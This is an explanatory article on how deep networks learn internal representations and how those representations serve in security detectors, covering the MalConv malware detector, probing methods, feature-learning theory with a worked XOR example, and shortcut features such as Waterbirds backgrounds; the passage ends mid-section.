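# Learned Representations in Deep Networks and Their Use as Security Detectors

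## What a learned representation is

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. It takes a raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the bytes of a program, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, until the last layer gives an answer. The lists in between are the network's internal representations. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right on a large set of labelled examples, and those weights determine the representations, so no engineer specifies them beforehand. This is called representation learning, or feature learning, and it has replaced much of the older practice of having a specialist decide what a program should measure.

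Many security tools classify learned representations to flag malicious software, forged images and recordings, or misuse of language models. Unlike a network that sorts photographs of birds, these tools receive some inputs from people who want the tool to be wrong.

### One file, from bytes to score

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) presented MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware from a program's bytes alone, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. MalConv is old but small enough to follow from end to end, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026), a paper on a newer detector of the same kind, still begins its history of the field with it.

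A program file is a long sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. MalConv takes up to 2 MB of them, a limit that *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) gives as 2²¹ bytes. The first layer looks up each byte in a table that holds eight numbers for every possible byte value. These eight numbers are the byte's embedding, and training sets them along with the network's other parameters. Using the raw byte values instead would imply that byte 65 is more like byte 66 than like byte 200. Raff and colleagues reject that because the same value can be part of an instruction in one place and a letter or part of an icon in another.

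The network next applies 128 filters. Each filter is a set of weights that produces one number for every stretch of 500 bytes, and the number is high where the stretch resembles the pattern encoded in the weights. (A second set of weights scales each response up or down, which makes this a "gated" convolution.) A full 2 MB file has about 4,200 such stretches, so the filters produce 128 rows of about 4,200 numbers. A step called global max-pooling then keeps only the largest number in each row. This deliberately discards the location of the match, because almost everything in a Windows program can be moved without changing what the program does. The network takes the maximum rather than the average because a telling fragment may occur only once in a file, and averaging would dilute its signal.

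The network reduces the file to 128 numbers, and a small final part of the network turns them into a score between 0 and 1. A file with a score of 0.5 or more counts as malware.

The 128 numbers are a **representation**, the list of activations (outputs) that a layer computes from an input x, usually written h(x). The **encoder** is the part of the network that produces the representation, and the **readout** is the function, generally a simple one, that turns it into a score. The network can be split into these two parts wherever is convenient, because every layer's output is a representation of the input. A **feature** is a property of the input that a representation encodes. For example, "this file is packed", meaning that most of its contents stay compressed or encrypted until it runs, would be a feature of MalConv's representation if the 128 numbers encoded it.

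The weights come from two ingredients. The **loss** is a number that measures how wrong the output is on labelled examples; a common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If MalConv gives a file a score of 0.9 and the file is indeed malicious, the loss is about 0.11. If the file is harmless, it is about 2.30. **Gradient descent** calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

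θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. MalConv has 134,632 weights, and Raff and colleagues first trained it on 400,000 files, half of them malicious. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so no term in it specifies what any of the 128 filters should respond to.

When features are written by hand, a person specifies what each number measures. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides eight groups of measurements for 1.1 million Windows programs, including the fields of the file's header, the system functions that the program imports, a count of each byte value and the number of web addresses in its text. Together they form a vector of 2,351 numbers per file. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), has 2,568, of which 88 record errors and warnings that arise while software parses the file. The designers included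 these 88 because they knew that malware is often malformed. An analyst can look up the meaning of any number in such a vector, whereas working out the meaning of a learned feature, such as MalConv's 57th filter, takes research.

Learning the features did not produce a better detector in this case. Anderson and Roth trained their own MalConv model on the files behind their dataset. When set to flag fewer than one harmless file in a thousand, it caught 92.2% of the malware. An off-the-shelf decision-tree method using the handwritten features caught 92.99%. The gap is small, neither model had much tuning, and the comparison is from 2018, so it mainly shows that the handwritten approach was a credible alternative.

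### Features as directions

Much of the work on reading representations rests on a guess about how they hold features, the **linear representation hypothesis**. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ(x) vⱼ

Each feature j has a fixed direction vⱼ in activation space, and aⱼ(x) is the feature's strength in the input x. The representation of x is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

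Suppose a layer has two activations, "packed" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and "carries a digital signature" has the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A file with strength 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second has the representation (0.4, 2.2). Neither activation alone represents "packed", but the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 recovers its strength of 2, and a weighted sum takes very little computation. The recovery is exact because the two directions are at right angles. When a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions (superposition), the directions can't all be at right angles, so the strength of one feature affects the readings of others.

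Two kinds of experiment support the hypothesis. Simple linear readouts recover many properties from activations, and pushing activations along the directions found this way often changes a model's output as expected. The hypothesis remains unproven, and its strongest form, that every feature is a direction, fits the evidence poorly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strongest form is almost certainly false for language models.

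Lee and colleagues also argue that the claim can be tested only once a model, a layer, a feature and a set of data are specified. Their best illustration is a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear readouts distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead used readouts on the same layers to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The layers had represented the stones linearly all along, but by owner rather than by color, which researchers had not thought to test first. Most of the networks in the survey are language models and none is a malware detector, so it is an assumption that MalConv's 128 numbers represent features linearly.

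### Present, recoverable, used

When people say that a network "knows" a file is packed, they may mean that the activations contain this information, that a simple readout can recover it, or that the network uses it to reach its answer. These are separate claims, but people regularly offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Presence, the weakest of these, requires only that some function, however complicated, could predict the property from h(x) better than chance. The raw bytes of a file meet this requirement for every property of the file, and so does any layer that loses no information. A predictor that beats chance on inputs it did not train on establishes presence, but one predictor's failure does not establish absence, because another might succeed.

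The standard tool for testing recoverability is a **probe**, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. But a probe can learn the task itself, rather than relying on what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. Its probes predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

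A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached most of that accuracy on almost any labelling of the words. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was clearly more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

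*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this method. It questions why memorisation should count against a probe, and recommends more complex probes because weak ones are more likely to misreport what a model has learned. That seems right for determining what information is present. The argument has less force against the claim that a simple readout can extract the information, which is what matters to someone building a detector on top of an existing network.

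To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates why with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, in that order. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly on every input, but setting that unit to zero or a million leaves the output at 9.

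Something similar happens in real models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words. It trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. Before removal, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.12% of the time, against 59.25% for always guessing the most common label. Removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%.

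Part of that second fall came from the number of directions removed. The procedure removed 585, and removing 585 random directions already lowered accuracy to 56.47%. The further drop of 44 points is the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech at that stage. For another property, the grammatical link between a word and its parent in the sentence, removing random directions lowered accuracy to 12.31% and targeted removal lowered it to 7.05%, so very little of the drop can be attributed to the property itself. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tries removal methods meant to be more precise.

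Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks that count objects. At some positions in the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from positions that no longer affected the prediction.

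A security detector that is itself a probe on another network only needs the relevant information to be recoverable from that network's representation, whether or not the network uses it. But an explanation of why MalConv flagged a particular file has to identify the information MalConv used, which a probe alone cannot establish.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A **detector** is a model that gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a **threshold**. It can err in two ways. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, and the **false-negative rate** is the share of harmful inputs that raise none. Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on 303,000 harmless and 303,000 malicious files. It is a decision-tree model on handwritten features, but the bookkeeping is the same for a network. With the threshold at a false-positive rate of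 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware, which works out as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 | 16,726 | 303,000 |
| Harmless files | 3,030 | 299,970 | 303,000 |

The false-negative rate is 16,726 out of 303,000, or 5.52%. Both rates divide by the number of files in one true class, so they don't depend on how common malware is, but the share of alarms that are genuine does. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of files are malware.

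The choice of threshold trades missed malicious files against false alarms. On Anderson and Roth's test set, with 100,000 files of each class, MalConv missed about 7,800 malicious files when the threshold allowed fewer than 100 false alarms. With the same network and scores, a threshold that allowed up to 1,000 false alarms reduced the misses to about 2,700.

Such rates describe how a detector performs on a particular collection of files. Raff and colleagues describe malware models whose harmless training examples came from a clean installation of Windows and a few common applications. The models learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", because that property separated the two classes in the collection and relying on it reduced the training loss. They then failed to generalise to files that an anti-virus company had gathered from real machines, where plenty of harmless software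 comes from other developers. Any learned detector can fail this way, since a feature that separates two classes in training may not separate them in use.

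## How training builds features from raw inputs

MalConv's filters begin as random numbers, and gradient descent turns them into detectors of particular byte patterns. To see how, take a smaller network with one hidden layer of N units. Unit i outputs hᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x), where wᵢ is its list of weights, wᵢ · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The readout combines the units as f = Σ aᵢhᵢ. If the loss is ½(y − f)², averaged over the training examples, one step of gradient descent changes the unit's weights by

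Δwᵢ = η × average of [(y − f) aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x]

The step adds a multiple of each training input x to the unit's weights wᵢ. The multiple depends on the error y − f, the unit's readout weight aᵢ and the slope σ′. Input patterns that occur with errors of one sign accumulate in wᵢ, while patterns unrelated to the error roughly cancel in the average. The unit then responds differently to the same inputs, so the representation has changed in a way that depends on the labels.

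### Lazy training and feature learning

The size of this change depends on how the designer scales the network. Suppose the network has N = 10,000 hidden units and the designer divides the sum of their contributions by √N, which is 100. To raise the output by 1, training has to raise the sum by 100, or 0.01 per unit. Activations with a typical size of 1 hardly change, and they change even less in wider networks. If the designer divides by N instead, the sum has to rise by 10,000, so each contribution has to change by about 1, and this amount is the same at any width.

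Division by √N leads to the **lazy regime**. The weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The list ∇f(x; θ₀) holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight at the start of training. It depends on the input but not on any label, so it works like a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much each feature counts. A simple model trained on EMBER's handwritten measurements also uses fixed features, but a person chose those with malware in mind. The product ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀) measures how similar two inputs are under the network's fixed features. It is called the **neural tangent kernel**, where a kernel is any similarity measure of this type. Lazy training amounts to predicting an input's label from the labels of similar training examples. The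 mathematics is well understood, but it can't explain how a network learns new features, because a network in this regime learns almost none.

Division by N leads to the **feature-learning regime**, also called rich learning, where the activations themselves adapt to the task. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single gradient step does there. They used very wide networks without the nonlinear function σ and described each layer by the table K of similarities between its representations of the n training inputs. Before the step, every layer has the same table as the raw inputs. After it, layer ℓ has

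K + (η² d_ℓ / n²) K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

In the simplest case, each training input resembles only itself, so K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry of the added table for examples i and j is then proportional to yᵢyⱼ. With labels of +1 and −1, the step makes examples with the same label more alike and examples with opposite labels less alike. The factor d_ℓ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so the change is thirty times as large in the fourth layer as in the first.

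Learning new features does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin compared predictions from the original and learned features on data in which one direction could vary more than the others. The learned features helped when that direction was strong enough and sufficiently related to the label. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, or the dominant direction was unrelated to the label, no step size made the learned features outperform the best predictor using the original ones.

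The strength of the training signal also affects which features a network learns. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, on tasks where only the final output has a label. When the signal was weak relative to the random variation in the weights, the recurrent network's representations matched those of an ordinary deep network with separate weights for each layer. Above a critical strength, the recurrent network's representations at different steps became correlated, while the ordinary network's did not. Both networks were learning features on both sides of the threshold, so the presence of feature learning alone does not determine which features result.

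### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Nobody has an exact account of which features training selects in a nonlinear network with several layers. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) offers an approximate one. It replaces gradient descent with Neural LoFi, an explicit procedure that builds a network one layer at a time and is meant to imitate early training. Here, z is the representation that enters a layer (the raw input, for the first layer), and the labels are coded to average zero, for instance +1 for malicious files and −1 for an equal number of harmless ones.

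The procedure first calculates the average of the representation weighted by the label:

u = E[y z]

Here E is the average over the training data. An entry of u is positive if the corresponding activation tends to be higher in malicious files, and near zero if its average is the same in both classes. The vector u is therefore the direction in activation space with the strongest linear relation to the label, and the procedure keeps it as a feature.

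Some useful properties leave no trace in u. An activation might average zero in both classes but take large values, positive or negative, only in malicious files. Two activations might each be uninformative while their product is telling. To find such cases, Neural LoFi builds a table with a row and a column for every activation:

C = E[y z zᵀ]

The entry of C in row j and column k is the average of y zⱼ zₖ. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀCv equals E[y (v · z)²], which measures how strongly the square of the feature v · z is associated with the label y. This measure is most positive or most negative when v is an eigenvector of C, a direction that C only scales or reverses (Cv = λv), and its value there is the eigenvalue λ. Neural LoFi keeps the few eigenvectors with the largest |λ|. It uses the absolute value because a feature that is large mainly in harmless files is as informative as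 one that is large mainly in malicious files.

The resulting list of features, g, is short and consists entirely of weighted sums. Stacking further weighted sums on top would produce nothing new, so the next operation is a nonlinear "lift":

z_next = σ(R g) / √p

R is a fixed table of random numbers, and p, the number of new activations, is large. The lift spreads the selected features over many random nonlinear combinations. The procedure then repeats with z_next in place of z. After the last layer, it fits an ordinary linear readout.

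The connection to gradient descent comes from the weight update at the start of this section. When all weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero, so the error y − f is nearly equal to the label. Dandi and colleagues show that the update for a unit's weights w is then approximately

Δw ≈ η (c₀ u + c₁ C w)

where c₀ and c₁ are numbers fixed by the random starting weights. The first term pushes w along u. The second multiplies w by C, and repeated multiplication enlarges the parts of w that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue of 1 has enlarged its part e⁵ ≈ 148 times, an eigenvalue of 0.2 has enlarged its part only e ≈ 2.7 times. Since c₁ is positive for some units and negative for others, large negative eigenvalues get the same treatment. The random table R stands in for the random mixture of directions with which the units began.

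### A worked example: XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Let the label be y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Size of x₁ − x₂ | Size of x₁ + x₂ | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
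| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Neither input alone helps predict the label. When x₁ is +1, the label is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the same is true of x₂, so u = (0, 0). A linear readout on the raw inputs can't do better than guessing on average.

In C, the diagonal entries are E[y x₁²] and E[y x₂²]. Because the squares are always 1, both equal the average label, which is 0. The other two entries are E[y x₁x₂] = −1. The matrix is

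C = [ 0 −1 ; −1 0 ]

Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, so x₁ − x₂ is a feature with eigenvalue +1. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), so x₁ + x₂ is a feature with eigenvalue −1. In the table, each feature is far from zero exactly when the label equals its eigenvalue.

Both features are still weighted sums and still average zero in each class. For the lift, take the absolute value as the nonlinear function. (Neural LoFi would use many random combinations, which contain the same information in a less tidy form.) The new activations are |x₁ − x₂| and |x₁ + x₂|, and

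(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) / 2 = y

for all four inputs. At this second layer the first-order term is no longer zero: E[y |x₁ − x₂|] = 1 and E[y |x₁ + x₂|] = −1. A pattern that no weighted sum of the raw inputs could express has become a weighted sum of two activations.

The filter has more to select from if we add 998 random inputs, unrelated to the label, to the original two. With unlimited data, the added inputs' rows and columns in C would be zero, and the filter would reduce the 1,000 dimensions to the two that matter. With limited data, chance correlations give the irrelevant directions nonzero eigenvalues too. According to random-matrix theory, the largest of these is about 2.6 for 1,000 training examples, large enough to hide the genuine eigenvalues of +1 and −1. For 10,000 examples it is about 0.7, and the genuine directions stand out.

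A method with fixed features needs more examples because it has to estimate a separate weight for each of the 499,500 pairs of inputs. For quadratic labels of this type and normally distributed inputs, Dandi and colleagues show that regression on fixed quadratic features needs on the order of d² examples, where d is the number of inputs. Selecting the leading eigenvectors of C takes on the order of d log d examples. For d = 1,000, leaving out constant factors, that is a million examples compared with about 7,000.

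### Relevance, complexity and depth

The selection rule can be written without matrices. Among all features φ that a weighted sum can extract from the current representation, Neural LoFi looks for the one that maximises

|E[y φ(x)²]| subject to ‖φ‖ = 1

The procedure maximises the feature's relevance to the label. The norm ‖φ‖ is the length of the weight vector that extracts the feature, and it serves as the measure of complexity. Fixing it at 1 prevents larger weights alone from increasing relevance. Suppose one activation has a relevance of 0.3. A second would have a relevance of 1 at full size, but the layer represents it at a tenth of that size. Relevance scales with the square of the size, so the second activation's relevance is 0.01, and the procedure selects the first even though it is the weaker predictor.

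Whether a feature is "simple" in this sense depends on the representation, not on how easily a person could describe it. In the XOR example, |x₁ − x₂| is unavailable to the first layer's filter, but at the next layer it is a single activation.

The amount of training data also limits which features a network learns. Dandi and colleagues predict that a feature becomes learnable once its relevance rises above a noise floor proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D is roughly the number of independent directions left to search. Quadrupling the data halves the noise floor. Weaker features therefore need larger training sets, and each feature emerges fairly abruptly as the training set grows. The two XOR directions, for example, emerge somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

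Depth helps because each lift changes what the next layer can learn from less data. Dandi and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the label depends on the inputs in stages. With 100 inputs, there are 10 hidden quantities, each a quadratic function of the inputs. Another quantity is a quadratic function of those 10, and the label is a simple function of it. This last quantity is a degree-four function of the raw inputs, so a method with fixed features would need on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to do better than guessing. Neural LoFi needs on the order of 100^2.5, or 100,000, because it recovers the 10 hidden quantities first and then only has to learn a quadratic function of them. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, its error dropped at about the predicted amount of data, and the relevant eigenvalues separated from the rest at the same point.

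This works only if each stage correlates detectably with the label. Otherwise, a network may be unable to learn a function from the available examples even if it can represent it. Consider y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, with four independent inputs of ±1. A deep network can represent this function as a composition of XOR-like steps. But no single input or pair of inputs correlates with the label, so u and C are both zero on the raw inputs and the filter has nothing to select. An extra random lift at the start would expose the pattern by creating activations that depend on pairs of inputs, but it would require a much larger search and more data.

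### Tests on photographs

The two-input example shows that the procedure can find features, but not that real networks find the same ones. To test whether they do, Dandi and colleagues used the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs.

Neural LoFi was compared with networks trained by gradient descent on between 100 and 50,000 images, and each comparison was repeated ten times. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when there were few images, or when gradient descent had run for only a short time. Gradient descent did better with enough images and steps. Its settings were not tuned for each amount of data, which may explain part of Neural LoFi's advantage with few images or steps. Neural LoFi also consistently beat a version that used the same random lifts without selecting features, so selecting features helped. Keeping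 as many features as possible did not always give the lowest error, and the best number stayed the same or rose as the training set grew, as the noise-floor argument predicts.

The researchers also tested the features more directly. They computed the eight leading eigenvectors from all 60,000 images, recomputed them on 100 random subsets of each smaller size, and measured how well the results agreed with the full-data versions. For each eigenvector, agreement rose sharply near the predicted number of images. The researchers describe the prediction as qualitative, meaning it is good for the order in which features appear and the approximate amount of data required.

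They also trained a four-layer network by gradient descent and compared the eight strongest directions in each layer with the features from Neural LoFi. When they trained one layer at a time for 200 steps each, the layer being trained moved towards the Neural LoFi features while the finished layers did not move. When they trained all layers together, the layers no longer moved in clear stages.

In a convolutional version, where filters scan small patches of the image as MalConv's scan stretches of bytes, the first eigenvector on raw pixels was a filter for color, and the next ones were filters for local contrast and edges. Deeper in the network, a feature that had responded to edges in general came to respond only to particular spatial patterns. In portraits, the label clearly influenced which pixels mattered. When the label was "high cheekbones", the important pixels were increasingly concentrated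 around the cheekbones in deeper layers, and the chin gradually stopped mattering. For "smiling", they stayed around the mouth and jaw in every layer.

Researchers observed this progression long before they had a theory of it. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the image patterns that activated each layer of a convolutional network. They found edge-like patterns in early layers and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, in later ones. The same year, Jason Yosinski and colleagues moved layers from a network trained on one task into a network for another. The early layers were useful for both tasks, but the later ones had specialised in the first. Dandi and colleagues cite both results among the facts that a theory of feature learning should explain. Neural LoFi is consistent with both because its first layer can use only simple patterns in the pixels, and every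 later layer starts from features already selected using the labels.

### How far the theory reaches

The proof that links Neural LoFi to gradient descent requires restrictive assumptions. Each layer's starting weights must be much smaller than those of the layer before, and training must proceed one layer at a time. The function σ must be smooth, although the photograph experiments mostly used one with a sharp corner at zero. The proof also covers only a short period, during which the term with C changes a unit's weights by much less than their starting length. The idea that the leading eigenvectors eventually dominate is therefore an extrapolation from the beginning of a trend.

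Dandi and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't depend on the ordering of weight sizes. A unit's random starting direction is unlikely to line up with any particular complicated pattern, and the likelihood falls as the pattern combines more inputs. Complicated patterns therefore contribute little to the averaged gradient at first. This argument relies on an assumption about how the data fill the activation space, and a check on CIFAR-10 was consistent with it. Neither argument covers the attention layers used in language models or long training, in which gradient descent revises early layers in response to later ones.

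The other two theories have different limits. Bhandarkar and Hanin give exact formulas for linear networks of any depth, but only after one training step. Bauer and colleagues describe networks at the end of training by gradient descent with added random noise, but not the order in which features appear. None of the three theories can be used to calculate, from a collection of programs, what MalConv's 57th filter will respond to.

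In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that partial theoretical results are starting to add up to a science comparable to mechanics in physics. They point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle is the complexity of the interactions. But they call present understanding "primitive" and say theory plays little role in how networks are trained day to day. Someone assessing a detector can use these results as a guide to which kinds of features training favours, but not to which ones that detector uses.

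### Features from unlabelled data

So far every training example has come with a label. For malware, an analyst or an existing anti-virus product has to supply it, which limits the amount of training data. **Self-supervised pretraining** avoids this limit by using part of the input as the label for the rest. BERT, the language model from the previous section, learned by filling in hidden words. Most current language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The same approach works for images with missing patches and programs with missing bytes. Gradient descent works as before, with the hidden part as y.

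A model can predict words well only if it represents properties that link one part of an input to another. Suppose a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word is "are". A model that doesn't represent whether the subject is singular or plural might give "is" and "are" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If it represents the subject as plural and gives "are" a probability of 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. Training therefore favours that feature without anyone having to label the subject as plural. This also explains why a linear probe could recover parts of speech from ELMo, which was trained to predict words without part-of-speech tags.

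The XOR example also works without labels. Suppose each input has a third number, x₃ = −x₁x₂, which is hidden during training, and the network learns to predict it from the rest. The calculation is the one above with x₃ in place of y, so the filter selects x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the lift produces |x₁ − x₂| and |x₁ + x₂|. A readout with two weights can later use these features to sort inputs by whether x₁ and x₂ differ. The hard part, finding the right directions, has already been done with unlabelled data, so a handful of labelled examples can be enough to fit the readout. Dandi and colleagues tested their procedure on photographs labelled by people, but their formulas apply to any y, including lists of numbers such as the pixels in a missing patch.

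After pretraining, a developer can keep the encoder fixed and train only a readout, in effect a probe, or continue training the whole network on the labelled task, which is called fine-tuning. Pretraining also makes the lazy regime seem less limiting. The straight-line approximation uses features fixed by the starting weights θ₀. If those weights come from pretraining instead of a random draw, the features can be good even if fine-tuning barely changes them. One pretrained encoder can serve many tasks, and such encoders are now common in detectors of generated images and in tools that monitor language models.

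Pretraining selects features for predicting the input, but a later task may depend on something else. Suppose each input in the example has a fourth number, x₄, that is random and unrelated to the other three. Every entry of C that involves x₄ is zero, whichever of the other numbers training hides, so the filter discards x₄. If the later task depends on x₄, the encoder's output lacks the information required for it. In a real network, some trace of x₄ would usually survive in the activations, but nothing in pretraining would have made it easy to read.

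In security, the property of interest is often a tiny part of the input. Suppose a program of 2²¹ bytes contains a malicious fragment of 200 bytes, and a model trains by predicting every byte in turn. The fragment accounts for about 0.01% of the predictions, so representing it well hardly lowers the loss. Features that help predict common library code and standard headers lower the loss more, because these recur in many files. When a model trains on malware labels instead, and that fragment is what separates the file from harmless ones, the whole loss on the file depends on detecting it. Fine-tuning can shift some of the model's emphasis back to such fragments, but it needs the labels that pretraining was meant to make unnecessary.

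## Why networks settle on shortcut features

A **shortcut feature** predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label true, such as "from Microsoft" in the malware models that Raff and colleagues described. Training favours features that are relevant to the label and easy to extract, regardless of whether they will stay relevant in other data.

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. By design, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land, so a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly.

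The background is a shortcut feature, which differs from both **noise** and the **causal feature**. Noise is related to the label only by chance in a particular sample, and that relation fades as the sample grows. The relation between bird and background comes from how the images were put together, so it stays at about 95% in a million images from the same source. The causal feature is the one that makes the label true, so changing it alone can change the correct label, while changing a shortcut alone does not. A duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, but a bird with a different bill and feet may not be.

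An **overfitted** model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples from the same source, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut usually does well on that test set too. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network with ordinary training scored 98.08% on Waterbirds when the test images had the same mix of backgrounds as the training images. But its **worst-group accuracy**, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was 70.65%.

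Networks also rely on shortcut features outside benchmarks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks for diagnosing pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays. The tokens differed between hospitals and had nothing to do with the patients' lungs.

### Digits above vehicles

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which the shortcut is never wrong, unlike in Waterbirds, where it sometimes is. Each image in the paper's MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the class.

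To find out which half of the image a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of another randomly chosen image. The network separated the classes no better than chance with random digits but as well as before with random vehicles, so its output depended entirely on the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports the same result for a ten-class version, in which the network's answers agreed with the digit about 99% of the time when digits and photographs no longer matched.

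Researchers call this tendency **simplicity bias**. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. If positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 on a number line and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, the boundary needs only one piece, a cut at zero. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four cuts.

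In one experiment, researchers trained networks on an artificial dataset with 50 inputs. Separating the classes takes one threshold on the first input, but four on any of the others. In a harder variant, they blurred the first input for 10% of the examples, which limited a rule using only that input to 95% accuracy, while any other input still allowed 100%. Networks relied on the first input anyway. A shortcut can therefore lower accuracy even on data from the same source as the training set. A held-out test would show the lower score, but not that a better feature was available.

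All of this evidence comes from datasets whose features researchers put there themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers do this because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. MNIST-CIFAR is also extreme in that nothing in its training images makes the digit the shortcut and the vehicle the right answer. The digit counts as a shortcut only because people want a vehicle classifier.

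### XOR with a shortcut

The XOR task from the previous section shows how gradient descent comes to favour the simpler feature. The label is still y = −x₁x₂, but a third input x₃ now equals the label with probability 1 − λ. All further inputs are random. At λ = 0.1, the rule "answer x₃" is right on 90% of examples, while the XOR rule is right on all of them. The examples where x₃ equals the label are the majority group, and the rest are the minority group.

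The first-order correlation of x₃ with the label is

E[y x₃] = (1 − λ)(+1) + λ(−1) = 1 − 2λ

which is 0.8 at λ = 0.1. For x₁ and x₂ it is still zero. The XOR signal appears only in the second-order table C, where its eigenvalues are +1 and −1, as before.

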